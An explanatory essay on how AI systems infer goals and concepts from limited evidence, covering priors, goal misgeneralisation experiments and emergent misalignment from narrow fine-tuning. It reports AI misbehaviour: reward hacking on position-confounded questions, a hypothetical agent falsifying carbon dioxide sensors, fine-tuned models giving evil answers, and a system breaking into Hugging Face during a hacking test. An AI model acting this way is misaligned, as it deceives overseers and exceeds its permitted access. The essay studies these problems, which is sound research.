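An even split between two answers may mean that they are equally good, or that one is much better in a way that few people had time to notice. Xing proves that if the defaults are unrestricted, any assignment of rewards can fit any set of choice frequencies. For instance, a reward difference of 10 with an attention multiplier of 0.1 and a default of −1 gives log-odds of 0, which is an even split.

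Xing concludes that neither a Bayesian prior nor more comparisons of the same sort can recover the reward by themselves. A prior would still yield an answer, but the comparisons would not have tested it.

A different kind of measurement can help. Xing analysed 31,854 trials in which 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer, but only 0.0001 bits about how large the difference was. People took an average of 2.2 seconds on ties and 1.4 seconds on the largest differences, so response time carried 0.035 bits about the size of the difference. These figures come from judgements of angle and may not carry over to judgements of AI answers, but they show that a weak signal from a new source can be more informative than many repetitions of the old one.

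### Grue, and a bank balance

The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in the 1950s that ordinary predictions have this problem too. He invented the word "grue" for things that are either examined before a certain date and green, or not examined before that date and blue. Until the date arrives, every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well. But the first implies that an emerald first examined after the date will be green, and the second implies that it will be blue.

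Goodman argued that "grue" seems more complicated than "green" only because of the words we start with. We need a date to define "grue", but someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen", which swaps the two colours, would need a date to define "green". He proposed trusting words that people have long used to make successful predictions. In Bayesian terms, this preference for "green" is a prior, because it doesn't come from how well the word fits the emeralds.

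Daniel Filan put a version of this to Armstrong on AXRP. Filan wants his bank balance to be high. An AI might conclude that he always wants it high, or that he wants it high until the Bitcoin blockchain, a public record that keeps growing, reaches a certain length, and low after that. Both meanings fit everything he has done so far. The blockchain reaches a new length almost every day, and such a flip could come at any of these new lengths.

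Armstrong answered that an AI should ignore flips of the "grue and bleen" kind unless it has evidence for them, just as people do with emeralds. If Filan had talked about cashing out on a certain date, or had called money evil, the AI would have such evidence.

This is good advice, but it is a prior. Filan said so in the interview, and Armstrong responded by naming places to get one. One is simplicity, because the flip adds complexity, though he didn't want to rely on that very much. Another is people's other values, which do not suddenly reverse for no reason. A third is people's own answers, since most would say no if asked whether they would like to want the opposite of what they want now once a blockchain grew.

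These considerations make the prior reasonable but don't replace it. The chain has already passed hundreds of thousands of lengths without reversing anyone's wishes, which rules out a flip at any of those lengths. But a flip at the next length is still consistent with all the evidence, and so is a meaning in which all of Filan's values flip together. Dismissing these possibilities requires assuming that new lengths will be like old ones.

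Asking people about their values produces new evidence, since someone who wanted to reverse their goals on a certain date might say so. But the AI then has to assume that their answers are connected to what they value. Armstrong accepted this on the podcast and referred to a paper he had written on the subject.

### Preferences and mistakes

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask whether Occam's razor, a general preference for simple explanations, is enough to work out what people want. People make mistakes, some of them systematic, so an observer has to decide which parts of their behaviour reflect their wishes and which reflect their failings.

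*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, loses a lot of sleep and misses the deadline anyway. Most of us would conclude that the student wanted to finish on time and underestimated the work. But someone who enjoys writing at night and doesn't care about deadlines could have done the same things.

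Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as two parts. The reward function, R, represents what the person wants. The planner, p, turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's skill, bias and confusion. The person's behaviour, π, is therefore p(R). They assume that the observer already knows π perfectly, so further observation cannot help. The only task left is to infer p and R from π.

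Behaviour alone does not rule out any reward function, because for every reward function there is a planner that ignores it and still produces the observed behaviour. The paper combines this with an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues: whatever an agent does, there is some reward function under which it loses at least half as much as it possibly could. An agent that has not ruled out any reward function could therefore incur a loss that large.

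A prior that favours simple explanations is the usual way out of results like this. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward together by the length of the shortest computer program that describes them. They then construct three absurd explanations that are almost as short as any explanation can be:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner carries out π anyway.
- The person gets a reward for doing whatever π prescribes, and the planner always takes the action with the largest immediate reward. Nobody ever makes a mistake.
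- The person hates doing whatever π prescribes, and the planner always takes the action with the smallest immediate reward.

Each of these three is short because a programmer can take the program for any explanation that produces π, run it to obtain π, and add a few lines to turn π into the alternative. A fourth alternative puts a minus sign in front of both parts of the sensible explanation, so that the person wants the opposite of what we thought and plans so perversely that the behaviour is the same. If the minus signs add five bits to the program, this reversed explanation starts with 1/32 of the weight of the sensible one, and no observation of the person will lower that ratio.

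The paper's argument is less secure where it claims that the sensible explanation is much more complex than the absurd ones, and Armstrong and Mindermann call this claim a conjecture. They point out that human biases are intricate. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's wishes and errors would have to include the sizes of such effects. People also disagree about what counts as rational, and nobody has found a simple way to extract preferences from behaviour.

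These arguments show that the sensible explanation is complicated. But human behaviour is complicated too, and the shortest program that produces it might contain something like real wishes and a flawed planner, because brains may work roughly that way. The absurd explanations would then be longer by the lines needed to construct them. An absurd explanation that is 20 bits longer would start with about a millionth of the sensible explanation's weight, and one that is five bits longer would start with 1/32. The number of extra bits depends on the programming language, and observing behaviour cannot determine which language to use.

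Another objection is that the argument proves too much. Physicists also divide what they observe into laws and starting conditions. An absurd theory could have no starting conditions and a single law listing everything that ever happens. Few people think this makes Occam's razor useless in physics.

Physicists, though, have two advantages. They can test the laws separately by setting up an experiment with new starting conditions. And if two theories agree about every possible experiment, it hardly matters which one an engineer uses, so a theory with two minus signs that cancel is harmless. But an AI that wants to help someone needs the reward R without p. If it takes the reward from the reversed explanation and pursues it competently, it will do the opposite of what the person wants.

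### Adding assumptions about people

Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that the task is hopeless. People often agree when they judge each other's wishes and mistakes, so they must share some assumptions beyond simplicity. The paper calls these normative assumptions and proposes finding a small set that would let an AI learn the rest from data.

Shah and colleagues tested two candidates on simulated agents with various biases. The agents moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty, and a neural network had to learn how the agents planned and infer which squares they valued. In one version, the researchers gave the network the true rewards for 7,000 of the 8,000 examples, so that it could learn the planning separately. In another, the network got no true rewards but first trained on simulated agents that planned perfectly, which biased it towards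 explanations in which agents are roughly rational.

A perfect planner pursuing the inferred rewards collected 89.5 per cent of the maximum reward when the network had the known rewards, and 86.4 per cent when it had the rational starting point. When the network had neither and learned a planner and the rewards together, the figure was 2.6 per cent.

The network that learned from nothing nevertheless predicted behaviour better. For agents that planned perfectly, it predicted 72.4 per cent of actions on new grids, compared with 63.6 per cent for the network that started from rational planning. Its score of 2.6 per cent was the same for all 12 kinds of agent, which suggests that its planner had learned to predict actions without using the rewards, much like the absurd explanation in which the person wants nothing. A developer who checked only the predictions would have chosen the wrong network.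 The agents were simple and artificial, but the experiment shows that the problem can occur in an ordinary trained network.

*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) proposes another assumption, that people value many things because those things lead to other things. De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin does not want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight. He infers this from values that nearly everyone has, such as health, and does not need to see the cousin run away from a scorpion.

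The same structure distinguishes between meanings that fit the same behaviour. If Miriam gets a flu vaccination, De Font-Reaulx would have an AI infer that she wants to avoid flu and believes the vaccine will help, although her behaviour also fits with her liking vaccinations. The value of the vaccination is then the reduction in her risk of flu multiplied by how much she minds having it. If flu disappeared, that value would fall to zero, but an AI that thought she liked being vaccinated would keep booking vaccinations.

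This would help with many new cases, including catastrophes that nobody has lived through. It would help less with people's most basic values, which they do not hold for the sake of anything else. It also assumes that people act sensibly, given their beliefs, to get what they want, which behaviour alone cannot establish.

### Four faults in a prior

A poor prior can fail in several ways, and extra data affects each of them differently.

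If the prior gives the true meaning no weight, the learner settles on whichever wrong meaning fits best and grows more confident in it as examples accumulate. Xing gives an example with three answers, A, B and C, in order of quality. People prefer A to B and A to C about 60 per cent of the time each, but they prefer B to C about 88 per cent of the time, because they give far more attention to the difference between B and C than to the difference in either other pair. The majority is right about every pair. Yet the standard model assumes equal attention to every pair, so no set of rewards in it can reproduce all three figures, and its best fit ranks B above A even with unlimited data.

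Xing found signs of such a misfit in 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. No single set of scores could explain the voting pattern, but the misfit was small, and varying attention is only one possible cause. The loss in Shah and colleagues' simulation was far larger. When agents made random errors but the network assumed perfect planning, the inferred rewards earned 8.5 per cent of the maximum, compared with 90.7 per cent when the network assumed random errors. Armstrong told the AXRP podcast that getting the right meaning onto the list is one of the bigger challenges, and that most of the problem is solved once it is there.

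If a prior gives the true meaning too little weight, a few examples can correct it, provided they distinguish that meaning from the others. Suppose that "dog" started with a weight of one in a million instead of one in a hundred. Four labelled huskies on grass would raise that weight to 0.85, and five would raise it to more than 0.99. Without such examples, the learner acts on "snow" indefinitely.

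A poor prior can lead an AI to adopt a meaning about the labels or the reward signal. Suppose an AI trains on videos of happy people and then fills the universe with such videos. Armstrong concedes that "make videos like these" is the best explanation of the training data, because it fits perfectly. He believes, but hasn't proved, that "make people happy" would rank close behind it for an AI with a good model of the world, since it fits far better than anything about stock prices or the moons of Jupiter.

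More data can make matters worse when a labeller's mistakes are predictable. Suppose a labeller makes two mistakes in a hundred labels, and one candidate meaning of "husky" is "whatever this labeller will call a husky". If that rule predicts the mistakes as well as the correct labels, it gives every label a probability of 1. The true meaning treats the mistakes as random noise, so it gives each of the two mistakes a probability of 2 per cent and each of the 98 correct labels a probability of 98 per cent. The full set of labels is then about 18,000 times more probable under the rule about the labeller than under the true meaning. With a thousand labels and the same error rate, that factor would have more than forty digits, enough to overcome a very unfavourable prior.

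Better labels would slow this down. The alternative is to exclude such meanings in advance. Armstrong hopes somebody will find a formula that identifies the capture of a reward signal without referring to human values, and puts the odds at about 40 per cent.

**A reversed meaning keeps some weight.** The blockchain flip and the explanation with two minus signs are both examples. If the intended meaning gives reward R, the reversed one gives −R. For an agent that averages over the two and gives the reversed meaning a weight of w, the average reward is (1 − 2w)R. At w = 0.01 this is 0.98R, and an agent with no other goals would behave exactly as if it were certain of the intended meaning. If w is above one half, the sign changes and the agent works against the person. An agent that picked one meaning at random, according to the weights, would work against the person one time in a hundred at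 w = 0.01. An agent that looks for a compromise between the two meanings can't find one, because whatever is better under R is worse under −R.

### Why optimisation makes the errors matter

All these faults could persist for years in a system that only classified ordinary cases. A photograph classifier doesn't choose which photographs people give it, so if huskies on grass are rare, its errors will be rare too. But an agent that acts on a goal chooses among possible outcomes, so it decides which cases come up.

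Suppose the goal an AI agent learned agrees with what people want for all but one in a million of its options. In that one case, the learned goal gives an enormous score to something worthless, such as falsifying the carbon dioxide sensors. If the agent picks an option at random, it will almost never choose the bad one. If it examines a thousand options and takes the highest-scoring, it has about a 0.1 per cent chance of choosing the bad one. With a million options the chance is 63 per cent, and with ten million it is more than 99.99 per cent. The chance rises because the agent searches more options, even though the learned goal is equally accurate in every case.

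The search also selects for errors in one direction, because the agent passes over good options that the learned goal scores too low and chooses bad options that the goal scores too high. Actually removing carbon dioxide takes energy and time, which limits how well honest options can score, but a false reading can be arbitrarily low. These errors don't lead the agent to a bad option if they are small compared with the real differences between options, or if the agent can't reach the options where they occur.

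A more capable agent has more of those options. As de Font-Reaulx notes, an AI that only chooses the next song needs to be right about a person's taste in music, while one that can affect far more of the world has to be right about far more of what people value. Many of these outcomes will be new, so the training examples will not have covered them. If the agent then learns from the same sensors it has falsified, it will receive feedback that it did well.

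## Which meanings trained neural networks favour

Nobody sets a neural network's prior directly, so researchers have to infer from its behaviour which meanings it favours. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from Britain's AI Security Institute, lists influences on that prior, including the architecture, the optimiser that adjusts the weights, the order of the training data, how text is split into tokens, and how people run the finished model. The institute complains that most explanations of failures outside the training distribution are after-the-fact stories, and it wants theories that could have predicted the failures.

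We can define a network's prior exactly by counting weight settings. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and each complete setting of them computes one rule. If we drew settings at random, a rule's prior probability would be the share of draws that computed it. Suppose we then discarded every setting that misclassified a training photograph. If 990 of every 1,000 remaining settings computed "snow" and 10 computed "dog", picking one of them at random would give a snow detector 99 times in 100.

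Rules that are simple for a neural network, though not necessarily for a person, seem to take up more than their share of its possible weight settings. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) cites a proof that, in wide networks, disproportionately large regions of weight space compute functions that a much narrower network could also compute. The paper leaves open whether this bias favours everything that a short program could compute, and what it implies for practical training, which adjusts the weights in small steps instead of drawing them at random.

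Pretraining changes the prior again, because a language model trained to predict enormous amounts of text begins its next round of training with weights that already reflect how people write and behave. Nobody can count the settings of such a model, so researchers use experiments to find which meanings it tends to learn. They train a network on cases where two meanings give the same answer, then test it on cases where the answers differ.

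### A coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game. They used reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries out actions and training strengthens the ones that lead to reward. The agent started at the left of each level and had to get past enemies and obstacles. It earned 10 points for touching a coin and nothing for anything else. During training the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward on every level.

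When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They call this goal misgeneralisation, where an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. They consider it potentially more dangerous than a loss of skill, because a competent agent can reach much worse situations than one that gets stuck.

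The coin did have a slight effect. Langosco and colleagues found that their agents missed it somewhat less often than they would have missed an invisible coin, which they could hit only by accident. Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels made the agents much more likely to go for it. Nearly all of this change came from those few levels, because the two goals could not be told apart in the other 98 per cent.

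A Bayesian learner updates fully on a single informative example, but ordinary reinforcement learning maximises average reward, so a case's influence is limited by how often it occurs. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves that training which accepts nearly optimal behaviour can therefore accept behaviour that fails when rare cases become common. The paper's example is a mouse looking for cheese that usually lies in one corner of a maze. Suppose a perfect run earns 1 point and the cheese lies elsewhere in one maze out of 1,000. A mouse that always runs to the corner then loses at most 0.001 points on average. If training accepts any behaviour within 0.001 points of the best possible average, it can accept this mouse, even though the mouse would almost always fail if the cheese were almost always elsewhere.

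The theorem shows that the wrong goal can survive training. Whether it does depends on the network's inductive bias, which the theorem leaves out.

Langosco and colleagues also found that two parts of one agent can learn different meanings from the same levels. The "actor" chooses the moves, and the "critic" estimates how much reward is still to come. Across 950 images, the critic's estimates were highest near the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the agent went through it and kept going right all 114 times it got there. If the actor had shared the critic's goal, the agent would have stayed at the wall, where the critic's estimate peaked. The critic had learned something like "be at the wall", while the actor had learned something like "keep going right".

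### Colour, shape and the green channel

In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then replaced the line with two objects, a yellow gem and a red line. The agent chose the gem 89 per cent of the time in 102 trials, excluding trials where it had to pass the red line to reach the gem. This looks like a prior that favours colour over shape.

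Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a flaw in the images. Shrinking each picture to the agent's resolution made lines invisible about half the time, but gems only about a fifth of the time. They built a simpler maze without this problem, and the first agent they trained in it still preferred the gem. They then trained 100 agents that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the sequence of mazes. Most agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, although several showed no preference. But when the researchers used a green line instead of a red one, many agents chose the line.

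This is because the network receives a picture as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. A yellow object has high values in both the red and green grids, so an agent can find a yellow line using the green grid alone. To such an agent, a green line looks much like a yellow one, while a red line is hard to see. Chance seems to have largely determined which grid an agent came to rely on. On plain black backgrounds, the agents divided roughly evenly between favouring red lines and favouring green ones, though many had no strong preference.

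This explains much, but not all, of the original result. An agent's choice between red and green lines accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in its choice between the yellow gem and the red line. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the gem, which suggests that shape also mattered to it. For most agents, "whatever is bright in this grid" described the goal better than "yellow things" or "lines", which were both poor descriptions. Human observers would probably not have listed brightness within the grid as a candidate meaning.

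Of 512 agents that learned to find a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still moving competently. A developer who trains one very large model sees only one of the possible outcomes and can't easily tell whether it is typical.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found nearly the reverse preference, with agents that tended to follow shape more than colour. They trained the agents in mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, and then offered them pairs of objects, most of them unlike the goal. Image networks of this type therefore have no fixed preference between colour and shape, and the result depends on the particular objects and mazes. The choices were still orderly enough that, when Brown and Young gave each object a single score for each agent,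 the scores correctly predicted which of two objects the agent would choose more often in about 90 per cent of pairs held back for testing.

They also tried to predict the preferences from an agent's training alone, across 298 agents and 276 pairs of objects. In their model, training on one goal raises the value of every object that resembles it. For an agent that starts with no preferences, the value of a new object is

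V · (φ′ · SSᵀφ) / (φ · SSᵀφ)

Here V is the training goal's final value, φ lists the goal's features, φ′ lists the new object's features, and the matrix S records how readily the network learns each feature. Suppose S gives shape a salience of 2 and colour a salience of 1, with no interaction between them. An object that shares only the goal's shape then gets 4/5 of its value, and one that shares only its colour gets 1/5. If V is 5, the two values are 4 and 1, and the model predicts that the agent will choose the matching shape about 20 times as often (e³ to 1). S therefore acts as a prior, and Brown and Young estimated it from behaviour.

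Brown and Young trained many of their agents on one goal and then on another. Preferences from the first stage often persisted after the second, even for features that the second goal lacked. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent's preference for it grew and the agent learned less about the new goal's other feature. A model fitted only to agents with one stage of training predicted the preferences of agents with two. However, a version that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well, so order explained only a small part of the differences between agents. Brown and Young used only one type of network. They also ran each agent's training only once, so some of what they measured may be the kind of chance variation that Ramanauskas and Şimşek found between seeds.

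### Fine-tuning a language model

Developers usually fine-tune a pretrained language model for a new task rather than train one from scratch. Fine-tuning means training the model further on a smaller set of examples. These examples are the evidence, and pretraining supplies most of the prior.

*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes an experiment much like the coin experiment, in which a model was trained on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always A. Every label was right, but the model learned to choose option A rather than the correct answer.

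Suppose a developer fine-tunes a chatbot on requests for code, each answered with code that contains a security hole. These examples fit both "write insecure code" and "harm the user". Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, recount how Betley and colleagues discovered by accident that such training can make a model behave badly on questions unrelated to code, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Turner, Soligo and colleagues, in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, report that experts surveyed before the first result was published found it highly unexpected. The experts had apparently given the narrow meaning much more weight.

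Other teams have since produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports. According to Li and colleagues, even training on unpopular tastes, such as a harmless fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, can cause it.

Li and colleagues also report that Soligo and colleagues (2026) found it easier to induce broad misalignment than task-specific misalignment. Fine-tuning usually trains a model to predict the answers and takes the questions as given. This is weak sampling, so the size principle, which favours narrower meanings, does not apply. If all the questions are medical, "give harmful advice" and "give harmful advice about medicine" predict the answers equally well, so which one the model learns depends on the prior. A network that already represents harmful advice in general may also need a smaller change to produce it everywhere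 than to produce it only in medicine.

Li and colleagues argue that a fine-tuned model's bad behaviour spreads most to questions that resemble the training examples. They offer this as a simpler account and dispute the proposal, made by several groups, that the model takes on an evil persona it learned from its training text. Before fine-tuning, they recorded the network's internal activity as it read each prompt, and measured how far the activity for each test prompt was from the average for the training prompts. Another language model then rated the fine-tuned model's answers from 0 (benign) to 100 (clearly evil).

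In a test on 822 Chatbot Arena prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way, answers to more distant prompts were less evil. Across 12 combinations of model and data set, the average rank correlation between a prompt's distance and the evilness of the answer was −0.73, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orderings. For the same models without the harmful training, it was −0.07.

The correlation is strong partly because of how Li and colleagues calculated it. They averaged the ratings over groups of up to 20 prompts, which hides much of the scatter between individual prompts. They also reported the layer that gave the best result, although many other layers showed the same trend. In three of the four data sets, open-ended requests also lay closer to the training examples than restrictive ones, such as translation requests. Open-ended requests leave more room for a harmful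 answer, which could account for some of the effect. The insecure-code data did not have this problem and still showed a clear correlation.

Changing the form of the examples gave more direct evidence. In one case, Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice, such as a false claim about who may donate blood, as computer code, along with the question it answered. Format changes like this reduced the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5 per cent on average, even though the content stayed the same. If the examples had simply taught the model to be evil, the format should have mattered much less.

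Li and colleagues also tested whether all misaligned models share one internal "misalignment direction", a pattern of activity that researchers can remove to make a model behave better. In a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice, removing the model's own direction cut the rate of misaligned answers from 4.48 to 1.30 per cent. Removing the direction found in another model, trained on insecure code, instead raised the rate to 15.28 per cent. The two kinds of training evidently changed the network in different ways.

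Their case against the persona account is weaker. They instructed four ordinary models to act evil, and the average correlation between distance and evil answers was close to zero. But that average included correlations of +0.69 for one model and −0.66 for another, and fine-tuning the second model gave almost the same figure, −0.65. A persona also doesn't have to appear equally in every conversation, since a cruel person might be cruel mainly in arguments. The results are evidence against a complete switch to an evil character, but they are compatible with a persona that some questions bring out more than others.

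### How stable the effect is

Researchers who tried to repeat these results have confirmed the effect but also found it fragile. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), narrow fine-tuning again produced misaligned models. A handful of good examples appeared to reverse the damage almost immediately, but this depended largely on a difference in answer length. With answers of equal length, the models again became susceptible to repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment.

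Li and colleagues found that adding one or a few random tokens to the end of eight standard questions could greatly change how evil the models' answers were, even though the meaning of the questions stayed largely the same. A pattern fitted to the models' earlier answers predicted these changes moderately well, with correlations between 0.53 and 0.75, but distance from the training data did not predict them.

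*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that most studies report a single misalignment rate, which can count a loss of ability as a change in values. Two models with similar rates can misbehave in very different ways, and the rate can be low even when one kind of behaviour has changed a lot. A developer who wants to know which meaning a model learned needs to see which behaviours changed.

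The prior can also change from one round of fine-tuning to the next. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model in two stages, first with its default settings and then under different opening instructions. It reports that, for every pair of tasks, the first stage made the lessons of the second spread more widely to other instructions. Companies often fine-tune models that another company has already fine-tuned, so they may get broader changes than the same examples would have caused in the original model.

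### Predicting how one value affects others

If pretraining supplies a stable prior, people should be able to predict how the effects of fine-tuning will spread before they fine-tune a model. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) compares how often fine-tuned models show a trait in different subject areas. After a probit transformation, which stretches out differences near 0 and 100 per cent, the rates in two areas often fall along a straight line across several model families. Someone who knew the line for two areas could measure the trait in one and estimate it in the other.

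The blog post *may research note* attempts something harder, which is to predict how training a model on one value changes its support for others. It uses nine rules from published guidelines for AI behaviour, including bans on white lies, stereotypes and exploiting people's psychological weaknesses. The experimenters fine-tuned a separate copy of a small language model, Olmo-2-7B, on each rule. They then tested every copy on all nine, using situations in which following the rule conflicted with something else, such as the user's autonomy. For each pair they calculated

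effect = (rate after training − rate before training) / (1 − rate before training)

If the original model put the ban on white lies first in 40 per cent of situations, and training it on stereotypes raised that to 55 per cent, the effect would be 0.15/0.60, or 0.25, because the training would have closed a quarter of the gap between 40 and 100 per cent.

Nine rules give 72 such effects of one rule on another. When the same model was trained on different samples of the data, the effects correlated at about 0.8, which sets a practical limit on how well they can be predicted. A different model trained on the same rules produced effects that correlated with the first model's at about 0.63. Some of this agreement may come from the two models' similar later training, but effects in a third model from another family also correlated strongly. Models therefore seem to share part of their prior over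 how values go together.

To predict the effects without training on each rule, the experimenters identified a pattern of internal activity for each rule by comparing the model's activity when it followed the rule with its activity when it broke the rule. They predicted that training on one rule would affect another more if the two patterns were more similar. These predictions correlated with the measured effects at about 0.32, which was better than comparing the wording of the rules but only about half as good as training another model and measuring the effects there. The result is preliminary because it comes from 72 overlapping pairs and fairly small models.

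### The number game with a language model

Language models can also learn a concept from examples in a prompt, with no change to their weights. Some researchers argue that this resembles Bayesian inference. In the number game, researchers can compare a model's answers with a known Bayesian calculation and with people's answers.

Bazigaran and Sohn gave the 255 example sets to o1-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, and asked it about every number from 1 to 100 ten times. The mismatch between its answers and the baseline Bayesian model was 0.56, compared with 0.36 for people. The version of the Bayesian model that best fitted o1-mini put all of the prior weight on rules, compared with nine-tenths for people. People judged numbers close to the examples more likely to belong, but o1-mini showed little sign of this.

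People and o1-mini differed most when given only one example. People who saw 15 accepted some nearby numbers and some multiples of five, but o1-mini rarely accepted anything except 15. The version of the Bayesian model that best fitted o1-mini's answers had no prior and chose the meaning with the highest likelihood. For a single 15, that meaning is the interval from 15 to 15, which gives the example a probability of 1 because it contains no other number. With more examples, o1-mini's answers moved closer to the Bayesian model's, and with four they were about as close as people's.

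This may reflect how o1-mini understood the question more than its grasp of numbers. The instructions were minimal, and someone who didn't realise that 15 stood for a wider concept might also say that only 15 belonged. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3-8B generalised less well than o1-mini and showed less systematic patterns. All four models date from 2024, so their scores are poor evidence about what current models would do.

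### Whether scale will supply a better prior

Larger models and more data have removed many particular failures, and some researchers expect further scaling to produce models that extend concepts about as well as people do. Armstrong argued in 2026 that it won't. He thinks people have an ability he calls strong generalisation, which lets them work and plan in new situations without losing track of what is going on. In his view, language models lack this ability and compensate by recombining vast amounts of training data. Engineers can usually get a model to solve a problem once they turn it into a benchmark, but each fix leaves other unfamiliar cases unsolved.

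Armstrong gave an informal demonstration with Claude Fable 5, a model from Anthropic, based on the story that Plato defined man as a featherless biped and Diogenes answered by holding up a plucked chicken. In Armstrong's version, a scientist defines humans by their upright stature and lack of natural clothing. A listener grabs "one of his fellows" by the neck and says that this fellow is too small, pale and stupid to be human. Another listener replies that the fellow fits the definition. Armstrong asked who was right, and Claude agreed with the second listener. Its answer mentioned the resemblance to the Diogenes story and suggested that the first listener should have found a plucked bird, but did not raise the possibility that the fellow might be a plucked bird.

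Armstrong thinks Claude could discuss the concepts it was given but did not check whether they suited the situation. He admits that the prompt was misleading, since "fellow" usually means a person, but says that this was the point. The demonstration is still weak, because it consists of one question to one model, with no human comparison group. Most readers would probably also take the fellow for a man, which is the correct reading in ordinary English.

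One reader of Armstrong's posts objected that the comparison with Diogenes's audience was unfair because the audience could see the bird, while the model had only a few words. The reader estimated that a five-token phrase carries around 83 bits of information. Armstrong granted that a model with a good system for describing scenes could solve this problem, but he expects such systems to fail elsewhere. He pointed to self-driving cars, which in his view still need human oversight because they can't handle new situations consistently. Driverless taxis already carry passengers in several cities, with remote staff available to help, so this example is better evidence of a remaining weakness than of a permanent limit.

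Another reader agreed that pretrained models generalise less well than people but thought critics exaggerate the gap. This reader suggested household robots as a better test than most benchmarks, because people constantly create situations at home that no developer has prepared for. Armstrong remarked that both sides can take the evidence as strong confirmation of their views. If a model succeeds where its predecessor failed, one side sees steady progress, while the other sees a fix for one more specific problem.

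His argument about values does not depend on current models being poor at generalising. A much larger model might work out exactly how people would extend "harm" to a new case and still pursue some other goal. The first reader made the related point that pretrained models understand human concepts fairly well, but later training to succeed at tasks distorts their goals. The reader's example was an OpenAI system that broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of its hacking skills. That incident makes it harder to argue that skills learned on benchmarks don't carry over to the real world. It also illustrates the danger Armstrong describes, because the system used its skills in a way its developers didn't intend.

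## Learning a prior from many related tasks

People who first hear the word "husky" when shown a dog in the snow expect it to refer to the dog and not the snow, probably in part because so many other names have worked that way. Charles Kemp, Amy Perfors and Joshua Tenenbaum modelled this kind of learning in *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models* (2007), using Goodman's example of bags of marbles. Suppose we open several bags and find that each contains only black marbles or only white ones. If the first marble from a new bag is black, we expect the rest to be black. If the earlier bags had all been mixtures, we could infer much less about the rest from one black marble.

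The mathematics is simple. Let q be the proportion of black marbles in a bag. The learner's prior over q is a symmetric Beta distribution, which has one parameter, α:

p(q) ∝ q^(α−1) · (1 − q)^(α−1)

When α is small, most of the weight lies near q = 0 and q = 1, so the learner expects uniform bags. When α is large, most of it lies near one half. After one black marble, the chance that the next one is black is

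(α + 1) / (2α + 1)

After one marble is drawn from a bag, the probability that the next has the same color is 1.1/1.2, or 0.92, if α is 0.1, and 11/21, or 0.52, if α is 10. Two learners with different values of α can therefore see the same marble and make very different predictions about the next one.

In a hierarchical model, the learner starts uncertain about α and infers it from earlier bags. Suppose it considers only the values 0.1 and 10, gives them equal weight, and draws two marbles from each of ten bags. In every pair, both marbles are the same colour. A matching pair has a probability of 0.92 if α is 0.1 and 0.52 if α is 10, so each bag favours 0.1 by a factor of 1.75. After ten bags, the odds are about 269 to 1 in favour of 0.1. A single pair of different colours would have favoured 10 by a factor of almost six.

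To learn about α, the learner needs at least two marbles from the same bag. One marble from each of a thousand bags would teach it nothing about α, because the first marble has an even chance of being black whatever α is. Similarly, a learner that saw each dog breed photographed on only one kind of ground couldn't tell that breed names have nothing to do with the ground. But if it saw poodles and beagles called by the same names on sand, carpet and grass, it could give "snow" less weight as a meaning of "husky" without ever seeing a husky on grass.

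### Turning a written prior into training tasks

In the marble example, the learner has to work out only one number, but a neural network's prior depends on a very large number of weights. Nobody knows how to set those weights by hand so that the network favours, for example, simple rules. In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2023) give a network a prior indirectly. They write the prior as a program and train the network on tasks that the program generates, a method they call inductive bias distillation.

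They began with a prior over formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow an abstract rule. For example, the rule "AB, repeated one or more times" gives AB, ABAB and ABABAB. The English phrase "under the vase on the table in the library" has a similar pattern. Their program builds rules at random from a few operations, such as joining strings, repeating them or choosing between two. Rules that need few operations come up most often, so the prior favours simple languages.

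They then drew 25,000 languages from this prior and used them for meta-learning, in which a system trains on many tasks to get better at learning new ones. For each language, the software copied the network, trained the copy on some strings and tested it on others from the same language. It then adjusted the original network so that a fresh copy would learn that language better from the same training. This procedure, called model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), produces a set of starting weights.

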